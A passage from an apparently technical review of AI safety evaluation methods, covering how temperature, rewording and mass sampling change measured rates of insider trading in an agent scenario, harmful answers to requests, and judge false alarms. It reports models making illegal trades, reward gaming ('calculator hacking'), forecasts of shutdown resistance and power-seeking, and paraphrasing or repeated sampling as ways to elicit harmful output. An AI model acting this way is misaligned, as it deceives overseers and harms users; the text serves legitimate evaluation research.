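The table omits the seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B, because Libert and colleagues do not assign it to any of these patterns. *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* describes another Aithos test, in which Llama traded in 77.3% of runs of the same scenario at T = 0.7. That is close to Mistral's level, but a result at one temperature cannot show a trend.

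Testing DeepSeek only at T = 0 would have shown a tenth of the harmful rate found at T = 0.6. Testing at a single temperature is still common. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (October 2026), a test of deception in software work, sets the temperature to 0 for models that allow it and uses the default settings for the rest. Some of the differences it finds between models could therefore come from different sampling settings.

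When Libert and colleagues repeated a batch of 300 runs six times at the same temperature, the rates varied by 3 to 10 points. Chance alone would produce about that much variation, since the highest and lowest of six such batches differ by about 7 points on average when the true rate is near one half. More surprisingly, the variation was no smaller at T = 0. Strictly greedy decoding would make every run of a fixed prompt identical, so the rate would be either 0 or 100%. Mistral's rate at T = 0 was neither, so its runs must have diverged, perhaps because of rounding differences like those that probably affected Larsen's greedy runs.

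### How far one branch explains the curves

The two-way branch formula predicts the direction of all three changing curves. They rise for DeepSeek and Qwen, which rarely trade at low temperatures, and fall for Mistral, which usually does.

For Qwen, the formula also comes close to the actual rates. If the logit for holding is 0.59 higher than the logit for trading, the model trades in 30% of runs at T = 0.7. The same gap gives the other values in the middle column.

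| Temperature | One branch, gap 0.59 | Qwen3 235B, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 12% | at least 16% |
| 0.5 | 23% | about 25% |
| 0.7 | 30% | about 30% |
| 1 | 36% | about 30% |

The measured curve rises a little faster and flattens sooner, but one choice between two options accounts for most of it.

Mistral's curve is much too flat for a single branch. The model traded in at least 59% of runs at T = 1. If a single branch decided the outcome, the gap in favour of trading would have to be at least 0.36, and the model would trade in at least 97% of runs at T = 0.1. The rate did not exceed 76% at any temperature. Mistral's decision probably depends on several choices in the text before the order, some of which are close to even.

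DeepSeek's peak is harder to explain, because in a single branch the probability of the less likely option never exceeds one half and never falls as temperature rises. At the peak, DeepSeek traded in 160 of 300 runs (53.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 59%), so the true rate may not have exceeded one half. Even then, the decline at higher temperatures would need an explanation.

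Two choices in a row can make the chance of a purchase peak at an intermediate temperature. Suppose the model first either dismisses the tip or considers it, and dismissing it has a logit 0.2 higher. If the model considers the tip, it then either buys or holds, and buying has a logit 1.5 higher. The chance of a purchase is then 12% at T = 0.1, 34% at T = 0.3, 39% at T = 0.6 and 37% at T = 1. At first, raising the temperature mainly makes the model more likely to consider the tip. Beyond about 0.6, it mainly makes a model that has considered the tip less likely to buy. If the model had several occasions to consider the tip, the overall chance of a purchase could exceed one half.

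Chance could also explain the peak, which is the highest of eleven noisy estimates. If DeepSeek's true rate were 50% at every temperature from T = 0.4 to T = 1, the highest of those seven batches would still be about 54% on average. Two batches of 300 with rates near 50% have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a small decline would mean little. Garbled text could lower the measured rate at high temperatures. In their main study, Libert and colleagues detected decisions by searching for a fixed text pattern. If they did the same in the sweep, a badly formed order would have counted as no trade.

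### Rewording the scenario

The wording of the scenario affected the harmful rate more than the temperature did. Libert and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7 and changed details that should not matter to the decision: the names of the agent, manager, company, stock and software tools, the formatting, and the phrasing of the messages. Some versions combined several of these changes, and they ran each version 300 times per model. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest harmful rates.

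| Model | Across eleven temperatures | Across rewordings at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 48.0 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | about 28 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 17 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not reported | 88.7 |

The usual comparison, 48 points for temperature against 88.7 for wording, takes its figures from two different models, DeepSeek and Llama. Comparing the two effects within each model is fairer, and wording still has the larger effect in all three cases where both figures exist. There were more wordings than temperatures, which tends to widen the range for wording, but sampling noise of a few points can't account for gaps of 20 to 54 points.

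The likely reason is that new wording changes the logits, so it can put a different option ahead, which temperature cannot do. If a single branch settled Llama's decision, a trading rate of 88.7% at T = 0.7 would mean that the logit for trading was 1.4 higher than the logit for not trading. No trades in 300 runs would mean that it was at least about 3.2 lower, so the rewording would have shifted the gap by more than 4.6.

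Changes to phrasing and sentence structure had by far the strongest effect. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was above 0.53 for these changes, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the company name and formatting, and 0.11 to 0.16 for the other names. But some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. In a sample that the foundation published in *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, a tip from "a reliable source" becomes one from "a contact", and the announcement is now due tomorrow. Both changes might reasonably matter to a human trader.

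The effect of the company name on Llama's behavior is harder to justify. Llama made the insider trade in 43.0% of runs as an agent of "Meridian Partners" and in 88.3% as an agent of "Phoenix Asset Management". Libert and colleagues write that some company names brought Llama's rate down to 0%, which does not fit the earlier post, where the rates for different company names span only 45 points. The 0% may have come from another kind of rewording.

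The temperature sweep used only the published wording, and the rewording test used only T = 0.7, so Aithos does not report how DeepSeek's temperature curve looks for other versions of the story. If a rewording makes trading the more likely choice, the formula predicts that the curve will slope the other way.

### The models that never traded

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS also made no insider trades in 27,000 runs of the reworded scenarios. If the runs were divided equally, each model had 9,000, which puts its average rate of insider trading across those wordings below about 1 in 3,000 with 95% confidence.

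The flat line across temperatures is less informative than it looks. If trading is the less likely option, its rate is highest at T = 1, so a model that never trades there should not trade at lower temperatures either. GPT-5 may also have been tested at only one temperature, because it rejects requests that set one. If intermediate software dropped the setting, its eleven points are eleven batches at the default temperature. GPT-OSS has downloadable weights and no such restriction.

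Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the zeros. The models may reject insider trading however someone presents it, or they may have learned in training to refuse this particular scenario, which had been public for about two years. The rewordings can't show which explanation is right because every version has the same plot.

A follow-up by the foundation, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, varied the length of the scenario to look for signs that models recognised it. It ran 200 rewritten versions, from much shorter to much longer, 100 times each per model. Claude Sonnet 4 never traded. Llama 3.3 traded in over 85% of runs with the published text but in only 1% with short versions. Qwen 3 traded in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones. A model that had learned to refuse the published scenario should instead behave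 best near the original text. The foundation suggests that these models may have learned the bad behaviour from the published scenario, but does not settle on a cause.

There is reason to doubt that explanation, because two of the models cannot have learned the behaviour from the published scenario. Claude Haiku 3 also traded most often near the published text, but its training data ended in August 2023, according to Anthropic, three months before the scenario became public. Llama 2, released in July 2023, traded more as the text approached the published length, and its rate stayed high for longer versions. Perhaps the models traded less with much shorter versions because those convey less of the pressure on Alpha.

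New scenarios better test whether good behaviour depends on a model recognising the scenario. In their main study, Libert and colleagues wrote three and ran nine models on them at T = 0.7. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak. It has been instructed to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. Each scenario had five paraphrases and five levels of severity, with 100 runs for each combination. At the same severity, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed by up to 99 points between paraphrases, and GPT-5.4's by up to 97. Both are later versions of models that never made the insider trade.

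Both answers to these dilemmas are defensible, so switching between them is not evidence that a model would break the law. It does mean that steadiness in the trading scenario is a poor guide to steadiness elsewhere, so the zeros, though good evidence about this scenario, are only weak evidence about how a model would respond to other temptations.

### A hidden policy or none at all

Libert and colleagues draw a larger question from the effect of wording. They call a model's mapping from situations to decisions its policy, and consider a policy coherent if it ignores irrelevant changes and responds to relevant ones. None of their nine models had a coherent policy across all three scenarios. They propose two hypotheses and find both compatible with the data:

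- The model has a stable underlying policy, and its decisions are that policy plus errors that depend on the wording. Competing training goals or weak moral reasoning might cause the errors.
- There is no underlying policy. A model that predicts the next token responds to the surface of the text by its nature, and the inconsistent decisions are all there is.

If the model has a stable policy, developers can train it to give the same decision for every paraphrase. If it doesn't, Libert and colleagues argue that training on outputs can't be enough and that safety has to come from controlling how people deploy the model, including its prompts, decoding settings and guardrails.

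Varying the temperature can't distinguish between the two. Temperature leaves the logits unchanged, so DeepSeek's 48-point change is consistent with fixed underlying probabilities. The wording results are more direct evidence, and they suggest that the idea of a stable policy has almost no predictive value for Llama. If errors can move a decision from 0 to 88.7%, knowing the policy would hardly help anyone predict what the model will do with the next version of the prompt.

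Claude Sonnet 4 is evidence against the view that no model has a policy. It refused at every temperature and with every name, length and phrasing that Aithos tried, so a next-token predictor can ignore the surface of the text in at least one situation. It may have refused because it recognised the plot, but recognising a plot through hundreds of rewordings takes much more than matching words. The two hypotheses may be true of different models, or of the same model in different situations. Training could help distinguish them. If a model has a hidden policy, teaching it to treat some paraphrases alike should also make its decisions steadier on paraphrases and scenarios that the training left out.

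### Two studies in which temperature changed little

Temperature doesn't always have a large effect, even in tests of deception. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception in 16 models without giving them any reason to deceive. Their puzzles list who can contact whom, for example that Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. The model then has to answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether Lucy can contact Alice. The correct answer is no, because nothing links Brandon to Anna.

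They calculate two scores. The behaviour score is based on how often a model gets the long puzzle wrong but correctly answers a shorter follow-up about the same missing link. The intention score compares accuracy on complete and broken chains to detect a bias towards inventing or denying links. Both scores use a reversed form of each question to cancel out any general preference for "Yes" or "No". For OpenAI models on puzzles with ten people, both scores stayed about the same between T = 0 and T = 1. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1.

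These scores may not measure deception. Shkolnikov objects that a model can fail a long puzzle and solve an easier one without hiding anything, and that the model gains nothing from misleading the user. If the scores mostly reflect failures of reasoning, their stability is only weak evidence about how temperature affects lying. It would match Renze and Guven's finding that temperatures up to 1 barely change average exam accuracy.

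The other study is about conformity. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents that choose between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, one agent sees what all the others support and picks a side. Groups often settled on the opinion opposite to the model's own leaning if enough agents started there. The probability of choosing the first opinion followed

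P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the majority's lead (from −1 to 1), β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. The researchers checked Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three pairs of opinions, and β and h hardly changed. The range is narrow, but it includes the temperatures at which DeepSeek and Qwen3 235B changed most in the trading scenario.

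This result is odd. The tanh formula is the two-way branch formula with 2β(m + h) in place of the gap divided by T, so if the randomness came from the decoder, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 should have cut β to a fifth. Most of the randomness probably came from the prompts, because De Marzo and colleagues gave the agents new random names and shuffled the list at every step. If the model leans strongly one way for each particular list, temperature has little effect, and P mainly reflects how many of the shuffled lists make it favour the first opinion.

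Something similar may apply to the contact puzzles, where each score averages over 1,000 differently worded questions. Their one-word answers also leave less room for small changes to build up than a trader's message does. The Aithos sweep repeated one fixed prompt 300 times, so all the variation must have come from the decoder or the hardware. A sweep over many rewordings of the trading scenario might well give a flatter average, because rises in some versions would offset falls in others.

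## Ten thousand answers to each harmful request

Larsen drew 20 answers to each request, and the Aithos Foundation ran its trading scenario 300 times at each temperature. Tests of that size can easily miss rare behaviour. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, there is a 97% chance that 300 runs will produce no harmful answers. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five models, almost 16 million answers in all.

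### One answer compared with ten thousand

The requests came from the StrongReject benchmark and were worded plainly, with no tricks to get around refusals. A judge model trained for that benchmark scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For example, one model was asked how to make a false passport. When it flatly refused, the answer scored 0. When it warned that this was illegal but then gave general steps "for educational purposes", the answer scored 0.75.

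The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer, first with a single greedy answer and then with 10,000 answers sampled at T = 1.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, that is a rise from one request to 56. All five models are small, and all but Olmo date from 2024.

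The comparison changes two things at once, the temperature and the number of answers. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, report results that separate them. They sent 100 plainly worded HarmBench requests to several small models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was:

| Answers per request | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
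|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | – | 31% | 31% |
| 100 | – | 44% | 56% |
| 1,000 | – | 61% | 71% |

A single random answer was no more likely to be harmful than the greedy one, so the increase comes from asking many times. The starting level is higher than in the other study because the requests were different and a score above 0.5 counted as harmful. Temperature mattered only at 100 answers or more.

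The odds formula for a two-way branch roughly predicts the size of that difference. Odds of 1 in 126 at T = 1 become 1 in 1,000 at T = 0.7, so sampling 1,000 answers at T = 0.7 should find about as much as sampling 126 at T = 1. Interpolating in the last column gives about 57%, close to the measured 61%. For Gemma 3 1B, the same calculation gives 37%, but the measured share was 45%, so lowering the temperature reduced the share less than the formula predicts.

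### What the share of requests measures

As with the turns in a reasoning trace, the chance of at least one harmful answer among k, each harmful with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The answers have to be independent, which they are when the same request goes to the same model each time in a new conversation.

| Chance per answer | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
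| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% includes every request that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, whether it drew one or 5,000. As few as 7 in 100,000 of all the model's answers could therefore be harmful. Even 10,000 safe answers don't prove that a request is safe, because its harmful rate could still be up to about 3 in 10,000.

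This also explains how the ranking of two models can change as the number of answers grows. Up to about 1,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond that it gave them to more. Suppose each answer from model A has a 1% chance of being harmful on 10% of requests and no chance on the rest, while each answer from model B has a 0.01% chance on 60% of requests.

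| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful rate | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Requests with harm in 100 answers | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Requests with harm in 10,000 answers | 10% | 38% |

Model B looks far worse after 10,000 answers to each request, but it gives the average user a harmful answer much less often. For most requests, someone who wants help with one particular thing and can ask thousands of times would still be more likely to get it from B.

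### False alarms

A judge that sometimes flags safe answers could produce the same results. If a model's answers were all safe and the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 tries, which is almost exactly Qwen2.5's figure. The last column shows how often the judge would have to be wrong to produce each model's result from safe answers alone.

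| Model | Requests with a flagged answer | False-alarm rate that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

Few validation tests are large enough to rule out false-alarm rates this low. To be 95% confident that a judge errs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 safe answers, a tester would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no mistakes. Angell and colleagues did not measure their judge's false-alarm rate, though they list the fallibility of such judges among the study's limitations. Their threshold of 0.75 is stricter than the 0.5 that Beyer and colleagues used with the same judge, which should reduce false alarms.

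If the judge were equally likely to flag safe answers from every model, false alarms could explain no more than Olmo's 17.9% in any row, and most of the Llama and Qwen results would be real. But the false-alarm rate may differ between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that the StrongReject judge had flagged, then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of them. Those judges were right only slightly more often than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model had written the answer. Since every answer in the test had already been flagged once, the result applies to difficult cases, and judges probably do much better on plain refusals.

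Beyer and colleagues also measured how often a flag is right by having two people check 400 flagged answers. When the judge had flagged only one of many answers to a request, the flag was right 54% of the time. For greedy answers they report 59%, but their corrected success rates imply about 79%, so one of those numbers is probably wrong. If every flagged request in the 10,000-answer experiment had only one flagged answer, and 54% of those flags were right, Llama-3.1-8B's share would fall from 74% to 40% and Olmo's from 18% to 10%.

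Even those lower figures could be too high, because the share of correct flags depends on how common real harm is. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one other, half the flags are correct. If real harm is ten times rarer and the judge makes just as many mistakes, only one flag in eleven is correct. Beyer and colleagues checked answers to requests that had mostly been reworked to get past refusals, so harm was probably more common in their sample.

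A smaller experiment suggests that much of the effect remains when a person checks the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when asked once. When it answered each request 100 times, the author judged that about 42% of requests had received at least one harmful answer. A strict automatic judge put the share at 50%, and a crude test that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase put it at 100%. But a judge has far fewer chances to be wrong with 100 answers than with 10,000.

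*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge about the same answer several times and counting it as harmful only if every verdict agrees. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers and its errors are independent, requiring two verdicts would cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100 million. Repetition doesn't help when the judge misreads a text the same way every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends requiring several flagged answers per request, which is more useful against a mistake about a single answer but also discards requests that do produce harmful answers, though very rarely.

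I would put more trust in the direction of the main result than in its exact size.

### Importance sampling

Generating 10,000 answers per request is expensive, and it still gives an imprecise estimate of how often rare harmful answers occur. If 10 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.05% to 0.18%. If only one is harmful, the interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

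Importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events, can get by with fewer answers. The tester draws them from a comparison model that resembles the real one but gives harmful answers much more often, then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues used a version of each model that they had made less safe. The estimate of the real model's harmful rate is

(1/k) × [h(x_1) p(x_1)/q(x_1) + … + h(x_k) p(x_k)/q(x_k)]

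Here x_1 to x_k are the answers drawn from the comparison model, and h is 1 if the judge labels an answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The real model writes answer x with probability p(x), and the comparison model writes it with probability q(x). Both p(x) and q(x) are products of token probabilities, so the tester needs those as well as the text.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the comparison model gives the same answer half the time. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 52 of 100 answers from the comparison model are harmful, the estimate is 52 × 0.0002/100, or 0.000104, which is close to the true rate of 0.0001. Sampling the real model directly would take about a million answers to reach the same precision.

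The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true rate. Each answer turns up with probability q(x) and contributes h(x) p(x)/q(x), so q(x) cancels:

Σ q(x) × h(x) p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) h(x)

The sum on the right is the real model's harmful rate. The cancellation works only if the comparison model can produce every harmful answer that the real model can.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many experiments, but it can still be badly wrong in any one of them. Suppose the real model's harmful answers come in two wordings, with probabilities of 0.00001 and 0.00009. The comparison model writes the first wording half the time and the second once in 1,000 tries. In about 90% of experiments with 100 answers, the second wording never appears and the estimate is about ten times too low. When it appears once, its weight of 0.09 makes the estimate about nine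 times too high.

Making the comparison model less safe therefore helps only up to a point, because it produces more harmful answers but they become less like the real model's, and the weights become more uneven. Angell and colleagues limited this by blending the two models' probabilities, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the comparison model likely to give the steadiest estimates. For most requests, the estimate from 1,000 weighted answers then agreed with the estimate from 10,000 ordinary ones. The overall saving was 10 to 20 times, far less than in the example with one harmful wording, because real harmful answers can be worded in many ways.

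The method also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and making up facts, two faults that appear without a harmful request. On 20 leading questions for each fault, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling for both models tested, and its advantage was greatest where the fault was rarest.

The agreement between the two methods is also modest evidence that many flagged answers at least resembled compliance. If most were ordinary refusals that the judge had flagged by mistake, a comparison model that seldom refuses would rarely produce them, and the weighted estimates would usually be too low. The agreement can't show that the answers contained anything useful, because both methods rely on the same judge.

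### Rewording the requests

Estimates that took less compute made it practical to test many wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, then estimated the rate of harmful answers for all 7,725 paraphrases. The table shows the estimates for two of the original requests and for the paraphrase of each with the highest estimated rate.

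| Model | Request | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | First | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | First | 0 | 14% |
| Phi-4 | Second | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Second | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Second | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

As in the trading scenario, wording has a larger effect than temperature. Under the two-way branch formula, raising T from 1 to 2 would increase odds of 1.3 in 10 million to only about 1 in 2,800.

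The smallest estimates deserve little trust. Nobody could check a rate of 5 in a trillion by direct sampling, and a judge that mistook one refusal in a million for a harmful answer would produce false positives far more often than that. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favours those that are too high by chance. But a direct test on 100 requests, with 100 answers to each, confirmed that rewording can have a large effect. The share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

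Angell and colleagues consider the paraphrases generally equivalent in meaning, but several of their published examples leave out words that made the harmful intent obvious. Part of the effect may therefore come from models responding reasonably to a milder request.

### Forecasting rare behaviour after release

A widely used model receives far more requests than any test contains. If it received a million requests a day and answered one in a million harmfully, it would give one harmful answer a day on average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from much smaller tests.

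They start with the probability that each test request draws the harmful behaviour, even if no sampled answer has shown it. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Suppose the top 1% of requests have a probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, while the number of requests needed to find one such case has grown tenfold. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third, the forecast is:

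| Number of requests | Highest probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

In general, the method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it:

−log(−log Q(n)) = a log n + b

One request in n has a probability of at least Q(n), and a and b are fitted constants. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, those values follow one of three standard distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel distribution applies here.

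They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all test sizes.

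The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test requests, was too low 72% of the time.

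In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, rather than sampling answers and judging them. This is quick, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per request and looked for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 1.5. However, that test extended to only 10,000 requests, and a refusal containing the keyword would have counted as harmful.

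Small chances of a harmful answer add up across different requests, so the overall risk doesn't come only from the request with the highest chance. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how likely a model was to make bad choices without being asked to, such as resisting a shutdown or seeking power. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under about 100,000 sets of background instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 points where no test instruction had made the bad choice more likely than the alternative. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

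All these forecasts depend on later requests resembling the test requests, and the paraphrase results show how much wording can matter. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most requests had versions in both groups. Predicting the worst case for entirely new requests would be harder.

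Another approach is to search for dangerous prompts while keeping track of how common they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts at random and used greedy decoding, so only the prompts varied by chance. They split a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If a tenth of prompts reach the first stage, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, the fourth stage has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 model answers, they could estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive output. Their prompts are artificial, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but don't predict rates in ordinary use.

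OpenAI has tested forecasts against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They compared the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about tool use. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

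For GPT-5.4, however, these forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. Its real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved.

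## Harmful answers reachable under top-p and top-k

Sampling can show that a model gives harmful answers, but no number of safe runs can show that it never will. Cut-offs such as top-p and top-k make it easier to study which texts a model can produce, because they set the probability of most possible texts to exactly zero. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) asked which requests can still lead to a harmful answer under these cut-offs.

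### A threshold that falls with length

The test needs a model, a request, a decoder with stated settings and a judge. A harmful answer is reachable if there is at least one text r that the judge labels harmful and that satisfies

Pr(r) ≥ ε × L_n

Here n is the number of tokens in r, and Pr(r) is the probability that the decoder produces exactly r after temperature and cut-offs are applied. L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary answer. Lin and colleagues estimated it from answers to harmless requests. The tester chooses ε, which sets how much less probable the harmful answer may be than an ordinary one.

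The threshold depends on length because every extra token makes a particular text less probable. Suppose each token of an ordinary answer has a probability of 0.8.

| Length | Probability of one ordinary answer | Threshold at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 11% | 1 in 93,000 |
| 50 tokens | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 700 million |
| 100 tokens | 1 in 4.9 billion | 1 in 49 trillion |

A fixed threshold of one in a million would let in very unusual ten-token answers and rule out perfectly ordinary answers of 100 tokens.

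Lin and colleagues usually set ε to 0.0001, which they say corresponds to harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 runs, but this is wrong for any single long answer. In the example, a 100-token text at the threshold would appear once in 49 trillion runs. The harmful rate is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful texts, so it would reach 1 in 10,000 only if the answer had about 4.9 billion wordings, each as likely as this one. Finding one reachable answer therefore sets a lower limit on the harmful rate, and that limit is usually tiny.

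### Eight models at their default settings

Lin and colleagues built a tool that searches the tree of possible answers for one that meets the definition. They gave it 128 plainly worded requests from 11 categories of harm and allowed ten minutes per request. The eight models all have downloadable weights and date from 2023 to 2025. The last two columns give the share of requests for which random sampling and the search each found a harmful answer. Random sampling was allowed to process as many tokens as the search did.

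| Model | Default settings | Random sampling | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | T = 0.9, top-p 0.6 | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | T = 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
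| Qwen 2.5 72B | T = 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | 3.9% | 7.0% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the search found harmful answers to about twice as many requests as random sampling did. For Vicuna and Gemma it added little, because their harmful answers were common enough for random sampling to find. Vicuna also has the strictest top-p in the table, but a strict top-p doesn't prevent harmful answers if complying is already the model's most probable choice.

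These shares are lower limits because many searches ran out of time. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89 of the 128 searches (69.5%) ran out of time, 31 found a harmful answer, and only 8 finished without finding one. The true share for that model could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. For Llama 3.1 70B, 53 searches ran out of time, so the true share is between 13% and 55%. Because these ranges overlap, the table doesn't show which of the two models is safer.

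The searches take so long because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. At its default settings, Llama 3.1 8B had about 2.33 possible tokens at each step, and the 70B model had 1.77. With that many options at every step, the smaller model has about 22 million possible 20-token openings and the larger one has about 91,000. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers could use the tool to prove that no harmful answer exists above some probability. They also describe it as a way of finding failures rather than a proof of safety, which fits the results better.

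Lowering ε moderately increased the share of requests for which the search found harmful answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 12.5% at ε = 1, 24.2% at 0.0001 and 31.3% at 0.00000001. At ε = 1, a harmful answer has to be at least as probable as an average ordinary text of the same length, so the answers found for 16 of the 128 requests were not unusually improbable. The figure for the smallest ε is probably the most incomplete, because a looser threshold leaves more of the tree to search in the same ten minutes.

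The judge is a weak point. Lin and colleagues compared five judges on Llama 2 during development and chose the one that led the tool to find the most harmful answers. That judge, a small Qwen model, gave a discovery rate of 70%, compared with 52.6% for a larger Qwen model and 35% for a simple word filter. The conditions must have differed from those of the main test, where the rate for Llama 2 was 7%. A judge that flags more answers may catch more harmful ones, or it may wrongly flag more harmless ones. In its main search, the tool checked an average of about 9,700 answers per request and needed only one to be judged harmful, so even a very low rate of false alarms would matter.

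### What each rule removes

Switching Llama 3.1 8B to top-k made a much larger difference than changing ε. Lin and colleagues tried k = 5, 10 and 20, and each time the search found a harmful answer to more than 90% of the requests.

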